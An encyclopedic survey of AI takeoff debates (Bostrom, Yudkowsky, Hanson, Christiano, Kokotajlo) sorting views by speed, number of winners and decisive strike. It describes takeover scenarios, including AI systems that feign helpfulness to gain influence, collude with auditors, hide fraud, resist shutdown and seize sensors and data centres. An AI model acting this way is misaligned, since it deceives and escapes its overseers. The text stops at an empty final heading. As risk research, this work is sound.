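# AI takeoff views that separate speed, a single winner and a decisive strike

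## Three claims about AI takeoff and the ways to combine them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers on the risks of AI have argued about it since the 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated how sudden and concentrated it would be. Much of the later vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

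The best-known story of an AI catastrophe combines three claims. AI ability rises sharply in a short time (a fast takeoff). One system ends up far ahead of all the others (a single winner). That system then takes control of the world in one planned move (a decisive strike). Sotala (2018) writes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that most discussion of the danger has roughly followed this story, and he thinks critics have a point when they complain that it depends on so many specific details.

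A town with twelve bakeries can illustrate the three claims. In a fast takeoff, new ovens would make bread ten times cheaper within a month, when such a change used to take thirty years. With a single winner, eleven bakeries would close and one would sell all the town's bread. In a decisive strike, a baker would buy all the flour in the county overnight so that nobody else could open the next day. Each of these could happen without the others. All twelve bakers could buy the new ovens in the same month, which would be a fast takeoff without a single winner. One baker could win every customer over thirty years by making slightly better bread, without a fast takeoff or a decisive strike. Four bakers could also buy up the flour together, which would be a decisive strike without a single winner.

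### What makes a takeoff fast

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between a roughly human-level machine and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological change, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call months, weeks or days fast and years or decades slow, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. Below, "fast" and "slow" have Cotton-Barratt and Ord's simpler meanings unless a writer uses them otherwise.

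When takeoff starts is a separate matter. A forecaster can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect gradual progress afterwards, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked. Sarma and colleagues think even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which human-level AI arrives very early, may fit a gradual takeoff.

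Other writers define takeoff less by its speed than by how surprising it is. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue of usages, builds on a measure from the researcher Katja Grace. She defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress would predict, and measures its size by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If AI made ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in a single week, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. A continuous takeoff has no such jump and stays roughly on the trend that an observer would have extrapolated from the past. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as how surprising this is. The difficulty is choosing which past period to extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in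 the eighteenth, so a careful extrapolation in 1800 would have missed the industrial revolution.

A takeoff can be continuous and still quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post discusses a model that Tom Davidson built as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, without any sudden jump in ability. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a probability of about 15% to a continuous takeoff of less than a year and about 60% to one of less than five years.

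A sample calculation in the blog post shows how this could happen. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers now need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years. By the time human-level AI arrives, the easier discoveries have been made, and the same doubling is assumed to take a hundred times more work, or 4 million researcher-years. On the post's figures, a developer that had just trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of its training hardware. They would finish the next doubling in about two weeks, though the post allows a month. Weaker AI will already have sped up the research, so the doubling time shortens gradually from two years. The calculation depends on 100 million workers being able to divide the research usefully, without sitting idle while they wait for computers or chips. Davidson's model represents both limits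 as adjustable numbers, and extreme values for either can prevent the explosion.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. The test doesn't cover the view that output will never double within a year. It and Bostrom's test can also give opposite results. If ordinary AI doubled output over four years, and then one laboratory's system went from human level to far beyond it in a week, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's. Such a case is worth considering because, as Sarma and colleagues stress, gains could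 pile up inside laboratories before anyone outside sees an effect.

Some of the oldest uses of these terms combine pace with the number of winners. Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", or "foom", means a single intelligence that quickly outgrows the world's power to control it. Hanson's main objection was that no one project would get far ahead of the rest. His view is called slow takeoff, although he argued that machine intelligence could make output double on a timescale of months. Christiano's essay also opens by combining the two, contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group" with a widely spread acceleration. In these writings, "fast" therefore refers to more than time.

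### Getting ahead, being able to take over, and taking over

"A single winner" can also mean several things. Writers call an outcome unipolar when one system or group controls the future, and multipolar when several independent ones share power. *The polarity problem* counts the actors with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that survive. Polarity describes the end state, so a project may be eight months ahead at some point and still end up sharing power with five rivals.

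Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) for a level of technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. It is unclear how large a lead this requires. In the discussion under Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter gave the example of the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men twice conquered large empires. Others answered that disease and local rebels had contributed much to these victories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner, replied years later in that discussion that an AI could use human factions in the same way.

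An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. The usual example is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and did not use them to seize the world. Even this example is shaky, because another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its land, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might not have defeated it, in which case the American lead was large but never decisive. Bostrom, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports, argues that many of the things that held humans back would not restrain a machine. For example, people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. That claim is about what the AI wants and how it treats risk, so evidence about its abilities cannot establish it.

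An AI might also strike without a DSA. Sotala imagines two AGIs, each of which could win if it prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so both have a reason to act early, even with poor odds. He uses the term major strategic advantage for enough power to do catastrophic harm, which he sets at ten million deaths or more, whether or not the AI wins. He also describes a DSA without a strike, in which an AI adviser gives a corporation such consistently good advice that the firm becomes too powerful for anyone to stop, without any open attack.

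Some newer accounts involve no decisive strike. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older stories of a sudden seizure of power with scenarios by Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate, and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which humans gradually lose influence.

### Two attempts to sort the views

By 2021 there were enough of these scenarios to confuse people who worked on them full time. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) sorted seven of them by three variables: whether AI capability jumps much faster than past progress would suggest, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the AI's goals come to differ from human ones. This difference can come from outer misalignment, where the system pursues a bad objective that developers trained it on, or from inner misalignment, where it picks up some other goal during training.

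They class two of the stories as fast. In "brain in a box", a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and its misalignment can be outer or inner. In "Flash Economy", by the researcher Andrew Critch, several systems become superintelligent over some months, agree to divide the Earth among themselves, and keep producing until humans can no longer live on it. The misalignment in this story is outer.

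The remaining five scenarios are slow. Only Kokotajlo's has a single winner, and its AI could be outer or inner misaligned. Critch's Production Web is a slower version of the Flash Economy. Christiano wrote the other three, which all involve many AI systems. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue crude targets (outer misalignment). In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, such systems eventually seize control of the sensors humans use to judge them. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, systems with goals of their own take over amid a cascade of breakdowns (inner misalignment).

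Clarke and Martin also cite a survey of leading researchers in AI safety and governance. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents gave 16% to the superintelligence story, 18% to part 1 of *What failure looks like* and 16% to part 2. The two parts, both slow stories with many systems, together received about twice as much as the superintelligence story. A quarter went to "other", though some of those answers were variations on the same three stories.

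Issa Rice's wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists views by person rather than by scenario. The question marks in the table are Rice's. On the page, "intelligence explosion" means the loop in which AI improves AI. The last row is Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which a growing set of task-specific services, rather than any single agent, has general ability.

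| Whose view | World much changed before the critical threshold? | Intelligence explosion? | One project suddenly ahead of everyone else combined? | DSA, or a single winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

The two classifications do not line up, although they look as if they should. Clarke and Martin measure "speed" against AI's own past, while Rice's third question, under the heading "discontinuity", is about how one project compares with its rivals at the same moment. Flash Economy is therefore fast for Clarke and Martin but has no discontinuity in Rice's sense, because several systems make the jump together.

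The last column of Rice's table causes more trouble because it combines DSA with a single winner and lists Christiano as a "no". Three of Christiano's stories in the other classification end in takeover, but someone who saw only Rice's table might conclude that he expects none. For Clarke and Martin, a takeover happens whenever AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, regardless of how many systems there are or how peacefully they gained that role. Their classification can therefore include both part 1 of *What failure looks like*, which involves no attack, and a story in which machines kill or disempower everyone. Rice also saw a difficulty with the merged column. A project with a DSA but no great lead in AI could probably use the DSA to gain such a lead soon afterwards, so a DSA without that lead looks unstable.

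### The eight combinations

With takeoff speed, the number of winners and the strike kept apart, there are eight possible positions.

| Takeoff | Winners | Decisive strike? | Who holds or describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One | Yes | Yudkowsky's foom; brain in a box |
| Fast | One | No | Apparently nobody has worked this out |
| Fast | Several | Yes | The argument that several superintelligences would act as one power |
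| Fast | Several | No | Drexler's AI services; Critch's Flash Economy |
| Slow | One | Yes | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff |
| Slow | One | No | Not worked out beyond a sketch: Sotala's corporate adviser |
| Slow | Several | Yes | Christiano's continuous takeoff that ends in an AI takeover |
| Slow | Several | No | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) and Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms; part 1 of *What failure looks like*; Production Web; Hanson, without the catastrophe |

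Several of these placements are debatable. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, the takeover comes through a cascade of failures that nobody fully planned, so on a strict reading of "strike" only Christiano's story about the sensors belongs in his row. Drexler's model describes who does the improving but not how fast, and it is among the fast views because it allows for a fast takeoff. Sotala doesn't specify a speed for his adviser story. Hanson is usually classed as slow, but an economy that doubled every few months would make his view fast in calendar time.

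The emptiest row combines a fast takeoff and a single winner with no strike. In a comment under Grace's post, a reader named Sebastian_Hagen describes what may be the closest example, a single system that holds ultimate power and mostly leaves society alone, apart from quietly disabling dangerous AI projects. Perhaps the row is empty because people who expect one sudden winner mostly fear a hostile one, which they would expect to strike.

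*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes two schools, which sit at the top and bottom of the table. The people around MIRI expect the rise of AI to be sudden, singular and catastrophic, and those around Open Philanthropy expect it to be gradual, multipolar and potentially survivable. Five of the six rows in between have at least a sketch of a view in them, and some have a good deal more. Since careful people hold only some of the three claims, the disagreement probably doesn't come from a single belief about how much power extra intelligence gives. Such a belief would tie the claims together. If a little more intelligence gave an enormous amount of power, AI would improve suddenly, the front-runner would leave everyone behind, and nothing could stop it from taking what it wants. None of this would follow if it gave only a little.

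## The two standard packages: one sudden winner, or slow growth shared by many

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that gains in intelligence could give one project power over everyone else, and Hanson argues that they could not. Each argument has several steps, and a reader can often accept one step and reject the next.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, and he accepts that they may greatly speed up economic growth. He and Yudkowsky argued on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

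### From general intelligence to a single winner

In Yudkowsky's scenario, as the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) summarises it, people build an AI that surpasses them in general intelligence, including the skill of building AIs. It soon builds a smarter AI, which builds a smarter one still. Within weeks or even hours, one of these AIs is smart enough to take over the world.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is one general ability. Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says that people wrongly put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. Observers might therefore watch AI improve for years, still think of it as dumb, and then see it cross the whole human range in about a month. This is a reason to expect AI to cross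 that range quickly, but it could do so at a steady pace. The comparison alone gives no reason to expect progress to speed up afterwards, and it doesn't show that only one project would be crossing the range.

If intelligence is general, a small improvement helps with every task. An AI that reasons a little better will also write better software and design better chips. Katja Grace's reading-group post on Bostrom's fourth chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, mentions an objection by the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would not speed up progress very much because the thinkers would soon be waiting for slower processes. Someone who agrees with Kelly can believe in general intelligence and still expect a slow takeoff.

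The most important of these tasks is improving AI itself. Bostrom describes progress with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point after which the AI supplies most of it the "crossover".

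In Bostrom's worked example, people apply a constant effort *c*, and the system's ability *I* doubles every 18 months. This can happen only if the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its ability, so that d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. He assumes that this continues after crossover, when the AI adds an effort equal to its own ability. The equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. At crossover *I* equals *c*, so ability is growing at twice the old rate, and the rate keeps rising as *I* rises. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the next two about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Just under 18 months after crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable.

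This example depends on improvement getting easier. Bostrom bases the 18-month doubling time roughly on the past growth of computing power and software. If the number of people doing the work was also doubling every 18 months, that growth would mean improvement had stayed equally hard. In that case, an AI that supplied all the effort itself would still grow exponentially in Bostrom's model, but the doublings would not get shorter. He offers both cases only as illustrations.

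He gives several reasons why improvement might be easy around human level. A system that understands text like a ten-year-old but reads at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project that began on cheap hardware could buy thousands of times as much. A commenter on Grace's post asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s on much of the web at an early stage, so this source of sudden gains has largely gone.

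Bostrom also imagines an AI that has a specialised part and a general-purpose part and always uses the better of their two answers. The general-purpose part could improve for a long time without any visible effect. Once it overtook the specialised part, the whole system would suddenly start improving at the general-purpose part's faster pace. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls his arguments for a fast takeoff circular, because they work only if the takeoff, or some key aspect of it, is already fast. That seems right about this example, because the general-purpose part has to be improving quickly from the start. The example explains why a fast takeoff could surprise people, but not why one would happen.

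Grace breaks Bostrom's case into ten steps and doesn't think it holds. The step she finds most controversial is that heavy investment in a human-level AI would either cause explosive growth by itself or soon bring the system to crossover. She uses Google to show how far away crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need to supply most of what its own staff use before the feedback became noticeable. Grace also found surprisingly little relationship between funding and technical progress in renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply and later fell. That is only one field, chosen for its unstable funding, but it is a reason to doubt that a surge of investment would speed up progress to match.

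### What the gaps between projects imply

To get from the speed of one system's improvement to a single winner, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the front-runner's likely lead. He looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed in the twentieth century and estimates, very roughly, how many months the second country took to catch up. In the table, "alone" means that the leader would finish a takeoff of that length before its rival began one.

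| Technology | Gap in months | One-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 | Alone | Alone | Overlap |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 | Alone | Alone | Overlap |
| Satellite launch | 4 | Alone | Overlap | Overlap |
| Human spaceflight | 1 | Alone | Overlap | Overlap |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 | Alone | Overlap | Overlap |
| Missile with several independent warheads | 60 | Alone | Alone | Overlap |

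A takeoff of a week would leave the leader alone in all six races, a takeoff of a year in half of them, and a takeoff of ten years in none. This fits Bostrom's judgement that an intermediate takeoff could go either way. Six races between two superpowers are a small sample, and all of them required a lot of physical equipment. Bostrom thinks that mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. The gap was again a few years, although the British kept their work secret.

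Overlapping takeoffs don't guarantee a shared outcome. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and a leader who is six months ahead. The leader finishes in month 12, while its rival will not reach crossover until month 15. A lead that looked modest at the start now separates a superintelligence from a system that still depends mostly on human researchers. If the leader had been only one month ahead, its rival would have finished in month 13, and the outcome would depend on what the leader could do in that month. In a simple model from *The polarity problem*, the length of the takeoff cancels out, and the outcome depends on the lag and on how long it takes to prepare an attack or a defence.

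The example also assumes that the lag stays at six months. Bostrom notes that a rival could shorten it by copying, but he expects copying to help less if the rival falls so far behind that it can no longer understand or use the leader's methods. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire. In the discussion under her *Superintelligence 7* post, Grace points out that most of a project's improvement before crossover comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. The leader could then pull away only in the months after crossover. Even so, Christiano, who expects continuous progress, agreed in the same discussion that a very fast change in ability would probably give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. He saw little reason to expect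 a decisive advantage without such a change.

The final step is from a single winner to a decisive strike. In 2008, Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected, saying in the debate that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, and says that it could be a democracy or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

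Yudkowsky's later argument puts more weight on the danger of this last step. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that by default people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The book includes a detailed takeover story, but the review on Astral Codex Ten notes that they offer it only as an example, so objections to one move in it do little damage to their case. A review in Lawfare names three questions that it thinks they leave open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Someone could agree with them that such an AI would want to take over and still doubt that it would succeed,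 particularly if weaker AI had already changed the world by then.

### From many skills to many winners

Hanson begins with a different account of intelligence. In his 2014 Overcoming Bias review of Bostrom's book, he defines it as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and computers both do such tasks by combining modules, each of which does one kind of work well. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but Hanson argues that this need not reflect a single general ability. The same pattern would appear if the modules varied independently, as long as most tasks used many of them. For example, if there are thirty modules and cooking and chess each use twenty, the two must share at least ten, so a person with good shared modules will tend to do well at both.

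If Hanson is right, no single improvement would make a mind smarter overall, so a project that wanted to be much better than the world at research would need much better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson says that in his nine years as an AI researcher, until about 1994, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. His experience ended long before modern machine learning, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes a remark that some of his forecasts have fared badly, because knowledge that people put into AI by hand no longer looks very valuable, but that nothing has challenged his basic economics. That distinction is reasonable, because his claim about trade could be true even if his claim about modules is wrong.

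Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In the debate, Hanson said Engelbart had the key insights, but good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how directly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Grace's Google arithmetic supports Yudkowsky here, since a better mouse speeds up only a small part of a researcher's work. But the same arithmetic means an AI would also stall if it could do only a small part of the research.

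According to Hanson, people who find an improvement usually sell access to it, which pays for their next project and lets others build on their work. A project that keeps its improvements to itself denies them to others but gives up that income. He compares one project building a superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith who forges "industry" on his own and threatens a city with it, when industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each advance, such as the steam engine, making the next one possible.

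But a project can buy other people's improvements as well as sell its own. One with rich backers could buy everything for sale, keep its own discoveries secret, and do without the income from selling them. Its lead would then depend on how much it could discover alone, which Hanson thinks is little and Yudkowsky thinks could be a great deal. Hanson had already listed factors that make competitors more or less unequal. Inequality grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks or firms share standards. After Hanson reworded the post, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor. He added that some resources are exclusive. For example, an AI that seized poorly protected computers across the internet could keep other AIs off them. By then they disagreed mostly about how strong each factor would be for AI.

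In his review, Hanson makes an exception to his conclusion for ems, which are software copies of human brains. He finds a sudden gain plausible for them because a copy that almost works is not very useful. The same could be true of any AI that did little until its last part was in place, so his case against sudden gains depends on half-finished systems being useful enough to sell.

A project also would not have to outgrow the whole world to control it. In the discussion under Grace's post, one commenter suggested that gaining control of the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough, and that an AI could also steal what others produced. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to seize a successful firm's assets than the firm would be to steal theirs. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity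 rose a thousandfold. His reply is strongest if governments have time to notice the firm's growth, so it depends partly on the speed of takeoff.

Hanson's premises don't determine that speed, since rival projects might all buy each improvement within days. His premises don't rule out a catastrophe either. Kokotajlo paraphrases a common version of the gradual view, in which coalitions of slightly weaker projects and AIs would always form to hold back the front-runner. Such a coalition could stop any one AI from ruling the others, but people could still lose control, since its members might be AIs too.

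## Continuous takeoff that still ends in an AI takeover: Paul Christiano's view

Paul Christiano expects AI to improve without a sudden jump and many projects to share the gains, but he still thinks AI systems could take control of the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that growth would be gradual. He described how people might lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019) and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). A reader can accept his argument about growth and still doubt these stories, so the two need separate tests.

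### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in one year (100%). AI Impacts notes that he also expects an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) before a two-year one (about 41%). He describes the fast view as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%. He expects AI that produces growth of about 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that produces far more.

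Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would already transform the world, because it would bring almost as much growth and military power. He reasons that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier a competitor could have spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Somebody would probably have done so.

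This is why a "slow" takeoff means larger effects earlier. Suppose two forecasters agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2040 and that world output will be 100 in 2035. On the fast view, output grows about 3% a year and reaches 113 in 2039. On the slow view, it could already have doubled to 200 by then. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point with two curves on one graph, where the slow curve is higher throughout. Yudkowsky, who went through Christiano's essay section by section in 2021, called this framing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so the large effects might also come at a later date.

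Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that a nearly finished technology can have almost no effect. An aeroplane that is almost good enough to fly stays on the ground. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building economies, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can. He thinks an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would therefore be nothing like a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replies that human brains evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet could also build nuclear plants, so a small change of design can bring very wide abilities, whatever the designer was aiming at.

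Yudkowsky compares AI that improves AI to a nuclear pile, where each neutron sets off a certain number of new ones on average. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in ten thousand rounds. Christiano says that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, but a mediocre and a great self-improver could differ as much as these two piles. The comparison works best for a process that does not grow until it crosses a threshold. AI research is already advancing through human effort, so weak AI help would speed up existing growth. For Yudkowsky's argument to work, AI would have to gain some important ability, such as redesigning itself without human help, nearly all at once.

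Christiano thinks most technologies have had useful weaker versions, and he names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He isn't certain that AI will follow this pattern, and a participant in one online discussion recorded his estimate as 70% for a slow takeoff and 30% for a fast one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his answer on human evolution, moved its author only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. It also points out that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

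AI revenue offers a rough check on the slow and fast views. In the early 2020s, a contributor to the debate supposed that on the fast view, AI's economic impact just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. The contributor expected revenue from large general-purpose models to be about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. In June 2025, OpenAI alone announced annualized revenue of $10 billion, so AI had passed through three of the six factors of ten without a sudden takeoff. For someone who had spread the chance of a fast takeoff evenly over the range, that doubles the odds of the slow view relative to the fast one. It would change Yudkowsky's view less, because he allowed that a company might earn a lot from, say, superhuman translation for six months before a later system killed everyone.

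### Getting what can be measured

Even if growth is gradual, things can go wrong without any single AI surprising anyone. Part one of *What failure looks like* starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which works. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. Machine learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error until it scores well, makes easily measured goals much easier to reach and helps less with the others.

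People would therefore use AI to pursue stand-ins for their goals, and the two would gradually diverge. Companies would use profit to measure the value they give customers, and would eventually make much of that profit through manipulation, theft and influence over regulators. Police departments would reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people could notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy became more complicated, people would hand the choice of measures to AI, which would have a measurable target of its own. In the end, millions of systems with simple goals would oppose any large attempt at reform.

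This scenario involves very many AI systems and no decisive strike. Humans don't lose control at any particular moment, and Christiano says people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, doubted in the discussion that the world could stay in this condition for long. He thought that if people had fairly well-behaved AI, they would use it to build better-behaved AI and undo the manipulation. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agreed. He said he had focused on this period because people could still act during it, and that an open takeover by machines might follow within about a year.

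### A seizure of power without a leader

In part two, some of the systems seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out huge numbers of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because scoring well would help it gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. Many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, and the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target, which suggests that training could produce influence-seeking systems often. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending.

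Once influence-seeking systems existed, they would be hard to remove. If people gave more power to systems that seemed helpful, seeming helpful would become the best way to gain power. People could use other AIs to catch the bad ones, but those AIs would have been trained in similar ways. For years these systems would mostly do useful work, give sensible advice and make money for their owners. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a police system might resist when officials tried to switch it off.

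Eventually society would depend so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seekers would gain more from a breakdown than from continued good behaviour. Christiano expects the breakdown to start with a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the failures make the shock worse, and more systems then fail or stop obeying. Afterwards people face many powerful systems that they can't get rid of. People could also lose control without visible destruction. For example, generals might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

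In Christiano's scenario, many AI systems seize power without a jump in ability or a single AI in the lead. Once people can no longer recover from a serious shock, the first one makes their loss of control irreversible. A Vox article took his word "influence" to mean influence over people, and Shulman complained that readers were missing the robot armies. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. He also expected the failure to come before a robot army could beat a united humanity, since AIs would have easier ways to win than a straightforward war.

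It is less clear how much the AIs would have to coordinate. One commenter argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. The world's leaders could wreck the world order today if they all launched coups at once, but nobody expects them to. Another commenter answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong agreement. Similarly, depositors can start a bank run without a plan if each of them can see that the bank is about to fail. The first commenter thought that coordination would be difficult if each AI had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Christiano's scenario therefore doesn't require the AIs to plan a takeover together, but it probably does require power to be concentrated enough for a limited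 number of defections to bring down the rest of the system.

### Fixes that hide the problem

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* has a more definite strike at the end, but begins with people handling AI rather well. AI systems run factories, shipping and investment funds, and help armies decide which drones to buy. Soon nobody understands why a factory has a particular design, so people judge the systems by results. In one case, an AI-run factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and its quarterly report looks excellent although the factory has no revenue to match.

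When someone discovers a false audit, the developers can easily correct the problem by training the AI on the corrected figures with a large penalty. The AI learns that the penalty for a fraud discovered next year outweighs the gain. But it has learned to avoid anything that will look bad later, rather than to care about honest accounts, and a fraud that nobody will ever discover still earns full reward. People also add more cameras, audit the auditors and monitor their email. Each improvement catches more frauds, and the undiscoverable ones become rarer and harder to carry out. This also makes the world safer for a while, which encourages people to hand over more of it to AI.

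Over time, machines come to build and maintain the sensors too. Automated watchdogs can produce a frightening story about anything, so people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. People would prevent any catastrophe that showed up in the forecasts, so the only kind left is one that leaves no trace in any report. Machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the data with pictures of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The story involves many AI systems and does include a strike, but people have lost control before it begins. They lose their last chance when they can no longer recognise a real warning, so experts in the story aren't surprised by the end.

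Christiano doesn't present this story as his main forecast. In it, alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) is harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts. He based it on a period of about three years from a slightly strange world to an explosion in AI progress, and guesses that the real figure could be anywhere from 3 to 30. He says a much faster takeoff would make the story more frightening, and a much slower one would give people time to solve the problems.

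The AIs in this story can win with less ability than a single AI that starts in a laboratory, because they already run the factories and drones. The trade-off, Martin writes in a follow-up to his and Clarke's classification of takeover scenarios, is that a slow takeover depends much more on competition. People have no time to respond to a sudden takeover, but in a slow one, something has to keep them using AI for years after it has started to misbehave. Critch's Production Web depends on competition even more.

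### Tom Davidson's numbers

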